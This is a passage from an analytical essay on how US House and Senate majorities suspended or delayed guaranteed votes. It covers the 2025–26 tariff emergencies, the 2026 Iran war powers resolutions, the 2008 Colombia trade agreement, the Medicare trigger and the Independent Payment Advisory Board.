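In February 2026 the leaders asked for another extension, through July 31. Speaker Mike Johnson argued that the House should wait for the Supreme Court to rule on whether the tariffs were lawful. This was a stronger reason than the one Republicans had given in 2018 for waiting a few weeks on Yemen, since a ruling against Trump could have made the vote unnecessary. But it did not justify preventing members from voting during the previous 11 months.

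On February 10 the House rejected the rule by 214 to 217. Three Republicans, Thomas Massie, Don Bacon and Kevin Kiley, voted with the Democrats. Two Republican votes against the rule would have been enough to defeat it, by 215 to 216. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, with six Republicans in favor.

The vote could not end the tariffs, because Trump could veto the resolution and its supporters were far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. But it confirmed that the leaders had been holding back a measure that could pass. As with the Yemen rules, party loyalty was stronger on the procedural question. Twice as many Republicans voted against the tariffs as had voted to allow the vote.

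### Comparing the methods

| | Rules that remove privilege | District work period clause | Tariff day-count rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders need | A majority vote for each rule | One vote on the rules package, then the Speaker's designation | A majority vote for each rule and each extension |
| What it covers | One resolution, or one country | All section 5(c) resolutions | Resolutions on particular emergencies |
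| Effect | Nobody can force a vote | A delay of up to about two weeks for each recess | Nobody can force a vote until the rule expires |
| How long it lasts | Usually until the Congress ends | Each designated recess | Until a date in the rule |
| What dissenters can do | Defeat the rule, or introduce a new resolution if the rule names only one | Little after the House adopts the package | Defeat the rule or any extension |

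Rules that remove privilege are the easiest to recognize, because their text provides that section 7 "shall not apply" to a resolution identified by number. A day-count rule is harder to follow, and members can describe it as a postponement, which should make it easier to win over those who don't want to be seen blocking a vote. Leaders usually attached either kind of provision to a rule for an unrelated bill, which gave members the same political cover as the farm bill had in 2018.

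The district work period clause is the least noticeable of these rules. Members adopt it on the first day of a Congress as part of a long package, before most of them know which wars they will want to vote on. A few dissenters can threaten to defeat the package, but they would have to hold up the whole House's rules to remove one clause. Once the package is adopted, the Speaker can use the clause without members' approval.

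For the other two methods, the size of the majority matters more than the wording. Fifteen members would have had to switch sides to defeat H.Res. 739 and 17 to defeat H.Res. 781, but in February 2026 two were enough. House majorities have been narrow since 2021, so a small group that cares about a war can now threaten a special rule, which Gabbard, acting alone in 2019, could not do.

The expiry date also helped the tariff dissenters. When a rule removes privilege until the end of a Congress, its opponents get one chance to defeat it, often at a day's notice. A rule that lasts only a few months may be easier to pass, because reluctant members can tell themselves they are only waiting, but leaders have to find the votes again when it expires. House Republicans found them in September 2025 but failed the next time, when more members had lost patience with the tariffs.

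## The Iran war votes of 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Congress had not authorized the war, so members could force votes on ending it, mainly through concurrent resolutions in the House and joint resolutions in the Senate. By December 1 the House had held at least six such votes and the Senate 15.

House leaders blocked votes on tariffs for most of 2025, but they let the Iran resolutions reach the floor. In May, when one was about to pass, they postponed the vote for two weeks, but it still passed. The Senate adopted it on June 23, the first time both chambers had adopted a section 5(c) resolution.

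### The votes in each chamber

Support in the House grew from a minority in March to a majority in June:

| Date | Resolution | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 5 | First Iran resolution | 212 | 219 | Failed |
| April 16 | H.Con.Res. 40 | 213 | 214 | Failed |
| May 14 | H.Con.Res. 75 | 212 | 212 | Failed on a tie |
| June 3 | H.Con.Res. 86 | 215 | 208 | Adopted |
| July 23 | H.Con.Res. 89 | 214 | 208 | Adopted |
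| September 15 | Probably H.Con.Res. 93 | 220 | 204 | Adopted |

In March, Thomas Massie and Warren Davidson were the only House Republicans to vote for the Iran war powers measure, according to Axios' *House rejects Iran war powers measure* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *House narrowly rejects resolution directing Trump to end ‘hostilities’ in Iran* (2026) reported that April's resolution failed by a single vote, with one member voting "present". In May, three Republicans voted in favor and the resolution failed in a tie, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House Lawmakers Reject Iran War Powers Effort in Tied Vote* (2026). Anderson mentions two failed votes before June, but there were three.

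The Senate's votes, from the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026), came up by several routes:

| Date | Measure | Question | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | S.J.Res. 104 | Discharge | 47–53 | Failed |
| March 18 | S.J.Res. 118 | Discharge | 47–53 | Failed |
| March 24 | S.J.Res. 116 | Discharge | 47–53 | Failed |
| April 15 | S.J.Res. 123 | Discharge | 47–52 | Failed |
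| April 22 | S.J.Res. 114 | Discharge | 46–51 | Failed |
| April 30 | S.J.Res. 184 | Discharge | 47–50 | Failed |
| May 13 | S.J.Res. 163 | Discharge | 49–50 | Failed |
| May 19 | S.J.Res. 185 | Discharge | 50–47 | Agreed to |
| June 16 | S.J.Res. 172 | Discharge | 47–48 | Failed |
| June 23 | H.Con.Res. 86 | Adoption | 50–48 | Agreed to |
| June 24 | S.J.Res. 185 | Motion to proceed | 47–50 | Failed |
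| July 23 | S.J.Res. 180 | Discharge | 47–49 | Failed |
| July 30 | S.J.Res. 181 | Discharge | 49–50 | Failed |
| September 24 | H.Con.Res. 89 | Adoption | 49–50 | Failed |
| November 19 | H.Con.Res. 93 | Adoption | 48–51 | Failed |

Only three of the 15 votes were on a resolution itself, and all three were on resolutions from the House. The Senate never reached a final vote on a joint resolution of its own.

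In each vote, 46 to 50 senators supported withdrawal and 47 to 53 opposed it, so attendance could decide the result. On May 19, four Republicans supported the resolution and three others were absent, according to Michigan Public's *Republicans call off vote on Iran war resolution* (2026). If those three had attended and voted no, the motion would have failed on a tie.

In January, Senate Republicans had used a point of order to remove privilege from the Venezuela resolution. They used it again on April 28, by 51 to 47, against a resolution on Cuba, but they did not use it against the Iran resolutions, one of which they defeated in a direct vote two days later. While the bombing continued, they could hardly have argued that there were no hostilities. The ceasefire that began around April 7 made that argument possible, but by then they were winning the direct votes anyway. When they lost one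 on May 19, they probably no longer had the majority needed for a point of order.

### Consent orders in place of privileged motions

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored H.Con.Res. 86. It directed the President to remove US forces from hostilities against Iran, except those needed to defend the United States or its allies from imminent attack. Members were cosponsoring it by April 20, so the committee's 15 days had probably run out, or nearly run out, by May 20.

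Meeks did not have to move to discharge the committee. On May 20 its Republican chair, Brian Mast, asked for unanimous consent to an order with these terms, which the Congressional Record prints in full:

- The House could consider the resolution "at any time", if Mast or someone he designated called it up.
- Mast and Meeks would each control half of an hour's debate.
- The House would then vote on adopting the resolution, with no other motion in between.

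Nobody objected. Meeks or any other member could have stopped the order with a single objection, so the sponsor had in effect accepted it.

He had good reasons to. Unlike section 7, the order guaranteed a vote on the resolution itself and set clear terms for the debate. It also ruled out a motion to recommit like the one that made the House's Yemen resolution lose its fast vote in 2019.

In exchange, Meeks let Mast decide when the debate would begin. A chair who opposes a resolution might never call it up, but this order, unlike the 2017 order on Yemen, did not suspend section 7. So if Mast had done nothing, a supporter of the resolution could presumably still have moved to discharge the committee.

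Mast called up H.Con.Res. 86 as soon as the House agreed to the order. He did the same on July 22 with H.Con.Res. 89, by Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, under an order with nearly identical terms. Jayapal, Meeks and Mast got 20 minutes each.

The spring resolutions came up in a similar way. Mast called up H.Con.Res. 40 under an order of April 15, and the House voted on April 16. The order for H.Con.Res. 75 dates from April 27, according to the Congressional Record, but the House did not vote until May 14. It is unclear whether Josh Gottheimer, that resolution's sponsor, wanted the 17-day delay or had to accept it.

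### The vote that leaders postponed

The debate on May 20 lasted about 45 minutes. Mast argued that there was nothing to end, because the ceasefire had held since early April and the number of US forces in the region was close to normal. Meeks replied that Trump had started a war without authorization and continued it past the 60-day limit. The White House maintained that the ceasefire had made the limit irrelevant.

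Randy Fine, a Florida Republican, objected to holding such votes at all. He said that each one prolonged the war by giving Iran hope that the United States would give up. Nobody can test this claim, and it would count against debating any ongoing war. But Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat who had fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, said that soldiers can concentrate on their mission only if they know somebody at home is asking hard questions about it.

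When the time ran out, the presiding officer called for a voice vote and announced that the noes appeared to have it. Meeks demanded the yeas and nays. The presiding officer then postponed the vote under clause 8 of House rule XX, which leaders use to group recorded votes instead of calling members to the floor after each debate.

The postponement was routine. The Congressional Record shows that the House had postponed the vote on H.Con.Res. 75 in the same way the week before, then held it as one of a series. But it explains how leaders could delay a privileged measure without removing its privilege. Privilege brings a measure to the floor, and the consent order set the terms of debate, but neither fixed the time of the roll call.

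Members expected to vote later that Wednesday, but Republican leaders postponed the vote because they were worried about attendance, according to Axios' *House Republicans scrap vote to rein in Trump's war in Iran*. On Thursday, eight Republicans and two Democrats were absent, according to Jewish Insider's *House Republicans delay Iran war powers vote, ahead of potential passage* (2026). Only one of those Republicans was likely to support the resolution. Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat who had voted no on May 14, was planning to vote yes. If everyone else had voted as they did the week before, the resolution would have passed by about 212 to 208.

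The leaders had scheduled five minutes for the preceding vote, on a women's museum, but kept it open for more than 45. Democrats shouted for them to close it. Jim McGovern, still the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, tried to ask what was going on, and the presiding officer shouted him down. Then the leaders canceled the Iran vote, and the House left for its Memorial Day recess.

Majority Leader Steve Scalise said some absent members wanted to vote on the resolution and would get the chance after the break. Meeks said, "We had the votes without question and they knew it." The two explanations are nearly the same, because most of the absent members were Republicans who would have voted no. Johnson left the chamber without answering reporters' questions.

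The delay may have broken the three-day limit in section 7(b). Three days from May 20 would have been May 23, and the House held no recorded vote to extend the time. However, the three days run from a committee's report, and the House had brought up H.Con.Res. 86 under a consent order, so House leaders could argue that the three days never began.

Jewish Insider noted that House rules did not allow the leaders to postpone the vote indefinitely. On June 2, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, got unanimous consent to hold it on June 3 "notwithstanding" clause 8, according to LegiScan's *US HCR86* (2026). This wording suggests that the rule would otherwise have required the vote sooner. The Democrats did not object to the last day of delay, perhaps to give their own members time to return.

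The House adopted the resolution on June 3 by 215 to 208. Its leaders had delayed the vote by two weeks, and they lost by a wider margin than they probably would have in May.

### Why they did not remove its privilege

Earlier House majorities suspended section 7 for Yemen and Syria, but the 2026 majority did not suspend it for Iran. No House leader appears to have explained why in public, so the reasons below are inferred from the votes.

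The most likely explanation is that the leaders could not count on winning a vote to suspend section 7. Suspending it over the sponsors' objections would have taken a special rule, and three Republicans, including Massie, had helped defeat a special rule on tariffs in February. By May, three other Republicans had also supported an Iran resolution at least once. Postponing the roll call required no vote, so dissenters could not vote it down.

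Some of those Republicans might still have supported their leaders on a procedural vote. But the 2018 farm bill rule passed only because five Democrats voted for it, and few Democrats would have voted with Republican leaders in 2026, when nearly the whole party voted against the war.

House leaders may also have wanted the votes at first, because they expected to win and a win was useful. Axios wrote that the March 5 vote amounted to an endorsement of Trump's campaign by Congress. A procedural block could not have produced such an endorsement. This reason weakened as the margin fell from seven votes to one and then to none.

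By the time House leaders looked certain to lose the vote on H.Con.Res. 86, it was late to change how the House would handle the resolution. The House had already finished debating it and agreed to vote on it without any other motion. To cancel that agreement, the leaders would have had to pass a special rule on a day when too few of their members were in Washington to defeat the resolution.

They also had less to lose than on a binding measure. This was a concurrent resolution, which most lawyers think did not bind Trump. That form also meant he could not veto it, although both Axios and Jewish Insider reported that he could.

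### How the Senate took up a concurrent resolution

The resolution then went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which had never released a section 5(c) resolution under the section 7 timetable. Anderson wrote on June 8 that he saw no clear reason for the committee to refuse this one, since it used the word "remove", which the committee had insisted on in 2020. But he was unsure what supporters could do if the committee ignored its deadline.

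Section 7 states what "shall" happen to a resolution but gives senators no motion to make it happen. If the committee kept the resolution and the presiding officer did not treat it as discharged, senators would have no pending business against which to raise a point of order. A senator could move to take up the resolution anyway, but opponents might be able to filibuster that motion. Anderson called this kind of obstruction "lawless" and could not identify a remedy.

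The two parties avoided the problem with another consent agreement. Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Thursday, June 18, 2026* (2026) gives its terms. The Senate would discharge the committee and take up H.Con.Res. 86 by June 25, at a time chosen by the majority leader with the minority leader's concurrence. The agreement set aside the cloture rule, so nobody could filibuster, and allowed up to six hours "for debate only", which excluded amendments.

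If the committee's 15 days began the day after the House vote, they ended on June 18. The deadline may therefore have given the Democrats some bargaining power, even though neither side knew whether it could be enforced. The published terms do not cite section 7.

The shared control over timing mattered when the Senate voted on June 23. Mitch McConnell was in the hospital and Dave McCormick was traveling with Trump, Roll Call reported. The resolution passed 50 to 48, with four Republicans (Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski, Rand Paul and Bill Cassidy) voting for it and one Democrat, John Fetterman, voting against it. If the two absent Republicans had voted no, it would have failed on a tie. In the House, Johnson's side had been able to wait for its members to come back, but Senate majority leader John Thune could not choose a different day without the Democrats' agreement, and only two more days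 were available.

The Senate did not amend the resolution, so it did not need to negotiate the text with the House, and Congress's work on it was finished. The agreement also left open whether section 7 can force a Senate vote when the majority refuses to cooperate.

### The reversal on June 24

The next day the Senate voted 47 to 50 against ending the war. The Senate had not withdrawn its approval of H.Con.Res. 86, and Congress's adoption of that resolution still stood. Jalonick, Sloan and colleagues (2026) could give a different impression when they wrote for the Associated Press, in *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them*, that Republican senators had "reversed course".

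The second vote was on a different measure, Tim Kaine's S.J.Res. 185, which would have had the force of law. The Senate had discharged it from committee on May 19, but the Democrats had not yet tried to take it up, probably because they doubted they would have enough votes with more Republicans present. They chose to bring up the House's resolution first and secure a symbolic win.

At a lunch on June 24, Trump berated Republican senators over the previous day's vote. He had just called off a ceremony to sign a housing bill that they were hoping to campaign on. That night, in what the AP described as an attempt to appease Trump, Republicans held a vote on taking up Kaine's resolution. Cassidy and Paul changed their votes, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate blocks effort to advance war powers resolution in reversal* (2026).

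Section 1013 lets any senator, including an opponent, move to take up a discharged resolution. The AP's account suggests that the Republicans used this rule to act when they could win. Sponsors run this risk when they leave a measure on the calendar while they look for more support.

A forced vote shows constituents where each member stands, but it also shows the President, who can retaliate against dissenters. In May, after Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supported an Iran resolution, Trump told reporters that voting against him "doesn't work out well". Fitzpatrick still planned to vote for the next one. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told the House that Trump had already ended the careers of a senator from Louisiana and a representative from Kentucky who had crossed him. Anderson, however, thinks the success of Trump's chosen challengers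 helped the resolutions by moving some Republicans to oppose the war.

### Votes after the fighting resumed

In July, Trump resumed strikes on Iran. By July 23, the military had carried out airstrikes 12 days in a row (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Trump was promising to retaliate for the deaths of several US service members.

Jayapal's H.Con.Res. 89 was longer than Meeks's resolution. In May, Mast had pressed the Democrats to say which forces they wanted to take out of the region. The new resolution stated that the United States could keep troops there for defensive purposes and did not have to withdraw any who were not fighting Iran. It also oddly directed Trump to "remove the use of" US forces from hostilities. The drafters may have adapted the 2020 resolution, which told him to "terminate the use of" force, by changing "terminate" to "remove", the verb that the Senate committee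 required.

The House adopted it on July 23. Hours later, the Senate refused to discharge another joint resolution, with Collins the only Republican in favor. A week later, Murkowski and Paul joined her, but the next attempt failed by one vote, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate blocks another Democratic Iran war powers push* (2026). Fetterman voted against it, and it would have succeeded if he had voted in favor.

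On September 15 the House adopted a third resolution by 220 to 204, its largest margin of the war. The resolution was most likely H.Con.Res. 93, which the Senate rejected in November.

The three House resolutions are the first set of cases that show how closely the Senate follows the section 7 timetable. The third column is based on the assumption that the Senate committee's 15 days began the day after the House vote.

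| Resolution | House adopted it | Last day for a Senate vote | Senate voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.Con.Res. 86 | June 3 | June 21 | June 23 |
| H.Con.Res. 89 | July 23 | August 10 | September 24 |
| H.Con.Res. 93 | Probably September 15 | October 3 | November 19 |

The first vote came two days late, under an agreement between the parties. The other two came more than six weeks late. Recesses account for part of the delay, but section 7 counts calendar days, and senators were still voting on other business on August 7, when the committee's time on H.Con.Res. 89 would have run out. The vote on H.Con.Res. 93 came after the November midterm elections.

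The official list has no recorded vote on discharging the committee or on taking up either resolution, so senators probably agreed on terms, as they had in June. A sponsor could expect the Senate to vote on a resolution that the House had adopted, but not by the deadline in the law. A vote two months later would be of little use in a war that might be over in weeks.

### What the resolutions achieved

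Trump called the four Republicans who voted for H.Con.Res. 86 "losers" and complained that they had made his job harder, according to CNN (2026). His reaction suggests the vote hurt him somewhat politically, but he still resumed the strikes less than a month later. By July 22 the war had killed 18 US service members, five more than Jayapal had counted in May.

The sponsors argued that the new strikes were illegal. Jayapal told the House that the June resolution "has the force of law", and Meeks said the courts had never struck down a concurrent resolution of both chambers. Jayapal's claim is hard to defend after *Chadha*. Meeks was right that no court has ruled on section 5(c), but in making the broader claim he overlooked the Supreme Court's second legislative veto decision of 1983, which concerned a concurrent resolution.

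Congress adopted H.Con.Res. 86 during a ceasefire, so even if section 5(c) is valid, government lawyers could argue that there were no hostilities to leave at the time, and that a direction to remove forces from one round of fighting did not forbid another. They could also rely on the exception for defense against imminent attack. The resolution's supporters would reply that all the fighting was part of one war, and that the exception applied only if the President respected the 60-day limit.

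Anderson thinks a concurrent resolution, like the vetoed Yemen resolution, can weaken the President's legal case without binding him. The executive branch claims that the President may use force on his own when important national interests are at stake and the operation is too limited to count as a war requiring Congress's approval. It bases this claim partly on Congress's past acceptance of such operations.

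That reasoning goes back to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a long-standing practice that Congress knew about and never questioned could help define the President's powers. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that those powers are weakest when the President acts against the "expressed or implied will of Congress". Anderson thinks both justices would have given weight to a concurrent resolution, because neither looked only at statutes to determine what Congress wanted.

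He also thinks a concurrent resolution may be better evidence than a vetoed joint resolution, although Congress has usually preferred joint resolutions. If Congress fails to override a veto, the joint resolution never takes effect, and the votes on it are only legislative history. A concurrent resolution is complete once both chambers adopt it, so judges who distrust legislative history may take it more seriously.

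The argument is plausible, but no court has tested it on Iran, and the record became less clear after Anderson wrote. The Senate refused to take up Kaine's resolution one day after adopting Meeks's, and it later rejected two more concurrent resolutions. Government lawyers could argue that these votes showed Congress no longer objected. But refusing to end a war is different from authorizing it, and Congress never authorized this one. When the House cast similarly conflicting votes on Kosovo in 1999, Tom Campbell and his colleagues sued and lost.

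Anderson had suggested that the Senate could strengthen H.Con.Res. 86 by adding a finding that the war violated the 60-day limit, creating a fast track for a later vote on cutting off the war's funding, or authorizing Congress to sue. The June 18 agreement barred amendments, which ruled out these changes but guaranteed supporters a vote on the existing text. Any change would also have sent the resolution back to the House, where it had passed by only seven votes.

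On July 22, Meeks announced a bill that would require the Speaker to sue the administration for ignoring the resolution, according to the Congressional Record. The Supreme Court has suggested that a chamber of Congress may be able to bring a case that individual members cannot. But the bill has no fast track in the House, so it would need a discharge petition or the help of the leaders who opposed the resolution.

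## Fast-track votes on trade, Medicare and base closures

House majorities have also set aside promised votes on subjects other than war. In 2008 the House used a one-sentence resolution to suspend the deadlines for a trade agreement with Colombia, and then another to suspend a procedure for controlling the cost of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people. In 2010 Congress tried to protect another Medicare procedure from later majorities, but repealed it in 2018. The procedure for closing military bases has held up better, because the bases close unless Congress passes a law to keep them open.

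### The bargain on trade agreements

From 1934, Congress let Presidents negotiate tariff cuts and put them into effect by proclamation. By the 1970s, trade talks focused on other barriers, such as import restrictions, and Congress did not want Presidents to carry out those agreements alone. The Trade Act of 1974 offered Presidents a fast vote on those agreements instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements*, the usual justification is that other governments need to know Congress will act on an agreement in the form they negotiated. If Congress could amend the bill that carries out the agreement, it might enact terms the other country had not accepted.

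Section 151 of the act sets out the steps:

1. On the day the President submits an agreement, the party leaders in each chamber, or members they choose, must introduce the President's bill. Nobody may amend it.
2. The House committee has 45 days. If it does not report the bill, it loses it automatically.
3. The House must vote within another 15 days. The motion to take up the bill is privileged, and debate on the bill lasts at most 20 hours.
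4. If the bill affects revenue, as tariff changes do, it has to pass the House first. The Senate committee then gets at least 15 days, and the Senate must vote within 15 more.

Only days when the chamber is in session count, so the House has up to 60 session days and the whole process can take 90.

These steps fill most of the gaps in section 7 of the War Powers Resolution. Committees in either chamber cannot hold on to the bill, the time for debate is fixed, and both chambers vote on the same text, so they have no differences to settle. But the first subsection of the U.S. Code's *Bills implementing trade agreements on nontariff barriers and resolutions approving commercial agreements* recognizes "the constitutional right of either House to change the rules" at any time.

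### Colombia in 2008

The United States and Colombia signed their trade agreement on November 22, 2006. *H.Res. 1092* (2008), a Republican bulletin for House members, explained that the President's fast-track authority had run out in 2007 but still covered agreements completed before then. Democrats had won control of Congress, and in May 2007 their leaders and President Bush agreed on new labor and environmental terms, which Colombia accepted. Many Democrats still opposed the agreement because of violence against Colombian trade unionists. Jim McGovern told the House that 17 had been assassinated in the first 12 weeks of 2008.

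Before a President submits a trade agreement, the tax committees usually hold a "mock markup", an informal session where they propose the text of the bill. Bush sent the Colombia agreement to Congress on April 8, 2008, without one and against the advice of Speaker Nancy Pelosi. John Boehner, the Republican leader, said Bush had no choice, because in 15 months of talks the Democrats had never committed to a vote. Pelosi said she had warned Bush that the bill would lose if the House took it up.

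Two days later the House adopted a special rule by 224 to 195, according to the Congressional Record's *Relating to the Consideration of H.R. 5724, United States-Colombia Trade Promotion Agreement* (2008). The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1092* (2008) provides that section 151(e)(1), which contains the deadlines, and section 151(f)(1), which contains the privileged motion, "shall not apply" to the Colombia bill. The ban on amendments stayed in force, but it hardly mattered once nobody could force the bill onto the floor.

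Republicans argued that the House was breaking a bargain. David Dreier, the senior Republican on the Rules Committee, listed what the law had required of the administration, including 90 days' notice before it began negotiating and another 90 before it signed. He counted 160 meetings with Congress before and during the negotiations and nearly 450 more since August 2007. In return, he said, Congress owed a timely vote on the agreement. Jim McCrery, a Louisiana Republican, pointed out that the rule "simply turns off the clock entirely" rather than moving the vote to a later date.

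Louise Slaughter, who chaired the Rules Committee, correctly replied that the 1974 law itself allowed the House to suspend the procedure. The Democrats' complaint that Bush had failed to consult them was weaker. They meant that he had not obtained the leaders' agreement on timing, but the statute requires only consultation. If a President needed the Speaker's consent, the deadlines would do little to secure a vote on an agreement that the Speaker opposed.

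Dreier also wanted to know why the House had to act at once, when the committee still had nearly all of its 45 days. He tried twice to question Pelosi during her speech, but she declined to yield. She may have preferred to remove the deadlines before they put pressure on her, especially in an election year. She said Congress should first do more for American workers, through measures such as unemployment insurance and public works. Boehner called this "political blackmail".

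McGovern voted for the rule and argued that the Speaker should be free to choose the best time for a vote on a trade agreement. Pete Sessions voted against it. Ten years later, when Republicans suspended the votes on Yemen, the two men had switched positions. The Colombia rule was easier to notice than the Yemen rules because it wasn't combined with a bill about wolves or farming, and the House debated it openly.

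Slaughter told members that the rule would have no effect on the Senate. That was formally true, but the bill had to pass the House first, so in practice the House had stopped action in both chambers. Neither chamber took up the agreement again in that Congress.

### What happened to the agreement

The agreement returned to Congress in 2011, under a Democratic President and a Republican House. By then Colombia had agreed with the United States to create a labor ministry, reform its criminal code and do more to protect union members. President Obama submitted a new bill on October 3. The House passed it 262 to 167 and the Senate 66 to 33 on October 12 (Villarreal 2011, *The U.S.-Colombia Free Trade Agreement*). Obama signed it on October 21, and the agreement took effect in May 2012.

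Once the leaders wanted the vote, they needed nine of the 90 session days the law allows. Even then, they didn't follow the statute exactly. The House adopted a special rule for the trade bills by 281 to 128, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 3078* (2011). It also voted on a motion to recommit, which section 151 forbids, and defeated it by 192 to 236, according to ProPublica.

Boehner had predicted that the 2008 suspension would kill the agreement, but it only delayed it by three and a half years. The delay hurt American exporters. Colombia's average tariff on their goods was 12.5 percent, while most Colombian goods already entered the United States duty-free, and Canada's own agreement with Colombia took effect in August 2011. Those who had wanted to wait could point to the labor plan, since the US trade office judged that Colombia had met most of its commitments. They might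 have got less if the House had voted in 2008. But a new President and a new House majority had also changed the politics, so it is hard to know how much the delay achieved.

Congress did not try to prevent another such suspension when it renewed fast track in 2015. Senators had complained that their chamber had no equivalent of the House's special rule, so the new law let either chamber withdraw fast track by passing a resolution finding that the President had not consulted enough. Senators can filibuster their version. The Congressional Research Service expected the House to find a special rule simpler than the resolution.

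### The Medicare trigger

Payroll taxes and premiums cover part of Medicare's cost, and general tax revenue covers most of the rest. A 2003 law added a prescription drug benefit, which increased the share from general revenue, and created a warning system. Every year Medicare's trustees project whether general revenue will pay for more than 45 percent of the program's spending in that year or any of the next six. If the answer is yes two years in a row, they issue a funding warning. The President must then propose legislation in response, and Congress must consider it quickly.

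The trustees issued their first warning in 2007, so the duties first applied in 2008. The table compares the House procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022) with what happened in 2008.

| Deadline | Step | In 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days after the President's budget | President proposes a bill | Bush did so on February 14 |
| Three days of session later | Party leaders introduce it | They did so on February 25 |
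| June 30 | House committees report a bill | They did not act on Bush's bill |
| July 30 | House votes on a bill that would fix the problem | House suspended the procedure on July 24 |
| At least 30 days after that | Any supporter of such a bill may move to discharge it | Nobody could |

The discharge motion was the main threat to the leaders. It needed the backing of a fifth of the House, or 87 members, to reach a vote. If a majority agreed to it, the House had to begin debating the bill within three session days, with up to five hours for the bill and ten for amendments. The Senate's guarantee was weaker. Senators could force a vote on taking a bill from committee, but opponents could still filibuster the bill.

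H.Res. 1368, which suspended the House procedure for the rest of that Congress, passed by 231 to 184, according to KFF Health News' *House Approves Delay of Medicare ‘Trigger’ Measure*. Alcee Hastings, the Florida Democrat who presented the resolution, called the trigger a "procedural gimmick" that Republicans had added in 2003 to win conservative votes for the drug benefit. He also warned of "chaos", according to the Congressional Record, because a bill could qualify with only the right title and a certificate from the Budget Committee, even if it contained provisions unrelated to Medicare.

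This was an exaggeration. The chair of the Budget Committee, who belonged to Hastings's own party, had to certify that a bill would bring general revenue back under 45 percent before anyone could move to discharge it. Once the House had agreed to one such motion, members could not make another that session.

Hastings's better argument was that a law Congress had enacted nine days earlier, over Bush's veto, had already fixed the funding problem. But his colleague Frank Pallone told the House that, by official estimates, general revenue would still pass 45 percent in 2014, only one year later than it would have without the law. The trustees issued another warning in 2009.

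Dreier replied that the trigger only required Congress to debate some savings and vote, not to adopt any particular ones. Bush's bill would have limited medical malpractice suits and cut the drug subsidy for people with high incomes. Dreier accused the Democrats of protecting their members from a hard vote. With an election little more than three months away, that was probably much of their reason for avoiding it.

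In January 2009 the House turned off the Medicare trigger for another two years with one line in its rules package, which passed 242 to 181, as KFF Health News' *House Eliminates Medicare ‘Trigger’ in Rules Package* reported.

According to the Congressional Research Service, no House between 2011 and April 2022 suspended the trigger again. The trigger still had little effect: the trustees had issued 11 warnings by then, but no President after Bush had sent Congress a proposal, and Congress had enacted nothing in response. The Bush and Obama administrations both argued that Congress cannot make a President propose legislation, because under the Constitution Presidents recommend the measures they themselves judge "necessary and expedient". The research service doubts this, since the law lets the President decide what to propose, but nobody has made a President comply. In 2026 the trustees issued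 a warning for the ninth year in a row, according to AARP (2026). The next proposal is due shortly after the budget for fiscal year 2028, according to McDermott+'s *Medicare trustees release annual report on Medicare’s financial status*.

The President's silence is only part of the explanation, because the House committees must report a bill whether or not the President proposes one. Members who wanted a vote could have tried to force it with 87 supporters. But a bill qualifies under the Medicare trigger only if it raises taxes or premiums or cuts Medicare spending by enough to get under the limit, and few members want to be responsible for that. On war powers, by contrast, some member has nearly always been eager to use the guaranteed-vote procedure.

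### The Independent Payment Advisory Board

A year after switching off the trigger for the second time, Democrats wrote a much stronger procedure into the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law. The act created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to propose ways of slowing the growth of Medicare spending per person. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had to carry out the Board's proposals unless Congress acted to change or stop them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board*. Under the trigger, by contrast, nothing changed unless Congress passed a bill.

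Starting in April 2013, Medicare's chief actuary was to calculate each year whether spending was growing too fast. If it was, the Board had to propose cuts. It could not ration care, raise premiums or restrict benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)*. Most of the savings would therefore have had to come from what Medicare paid hospitals, doctors, insurers and drug companies.

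The act also let Congress replace the Board's cuts with its own on a fast track, but neither chamber was supposed to consider a replacement that saved less or any bill that changed these procedures. The Senate could waive these restrictions only with the votes of three-fifths of all senators, though such a threshold probably could not bind a later Senate. The act set no special threshold for the House.

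The act offered one fast way to abolish the Board. Members had to introduce a joint resolution, in wording the act prescribed, by February 1, 2017. Congress then had to enact it by August 15 of that year, with three-fifths of the members of each chamber voting for it.

Opponents of the Board tried to use this window. Phil Roe, a Republican, and Raul Ruiz, a Democrat, introduced a resolution in the House. In the Senate, 25 Republicans sponsored another on the last permitted day, but it died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US SJR17* (2017). In July, Grealy (2017), in *Examining Bipartisan Legislation to Improve the Medicare Program*, reminded a House committee that such a resolution would face no amendments and no filibuster. But the resolution still needed 60 votes in the Senate, so avoiding a filibuster helped little.

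The window closed in August with the Board still in the law. On November 2 the House took up an ordinary bill, H.R. 849, to repeal it. The special rule for the bill stated that "All points of order against consideration of the bill are waived", according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 849, Protecting Seniors' Access to Medicare Act* (2017). That standard sentence let a simple majority set aside the act's ban on considering any change. The House passed the bill, and Congress then included the repeal in the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018, which became law on February 9. Well over 60 senators voted for that act, so the three-fifths requirement would not have stopped the repeal.

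Repeal through ordinary legislation was easier than through the special procedure the drafters had provided. It needed only a simple majority in the House, was no harder to pass in the Senate, and had no deadline. Supporters could also attach it to a budget deal that both parties wanted.

The Board never made a proposal. No President had appointed anyone to it, and Medicare spending had grown too slowly to require cuts. Even so, hundreds of organizations wanted it abolished and a majority of the House had cosponsored the repeal bill, Grealy told the committee. The drafters had protected the procedure against a narrow majority acting quickly, but the opposition was broad and had eight years to organize.

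### Base closures

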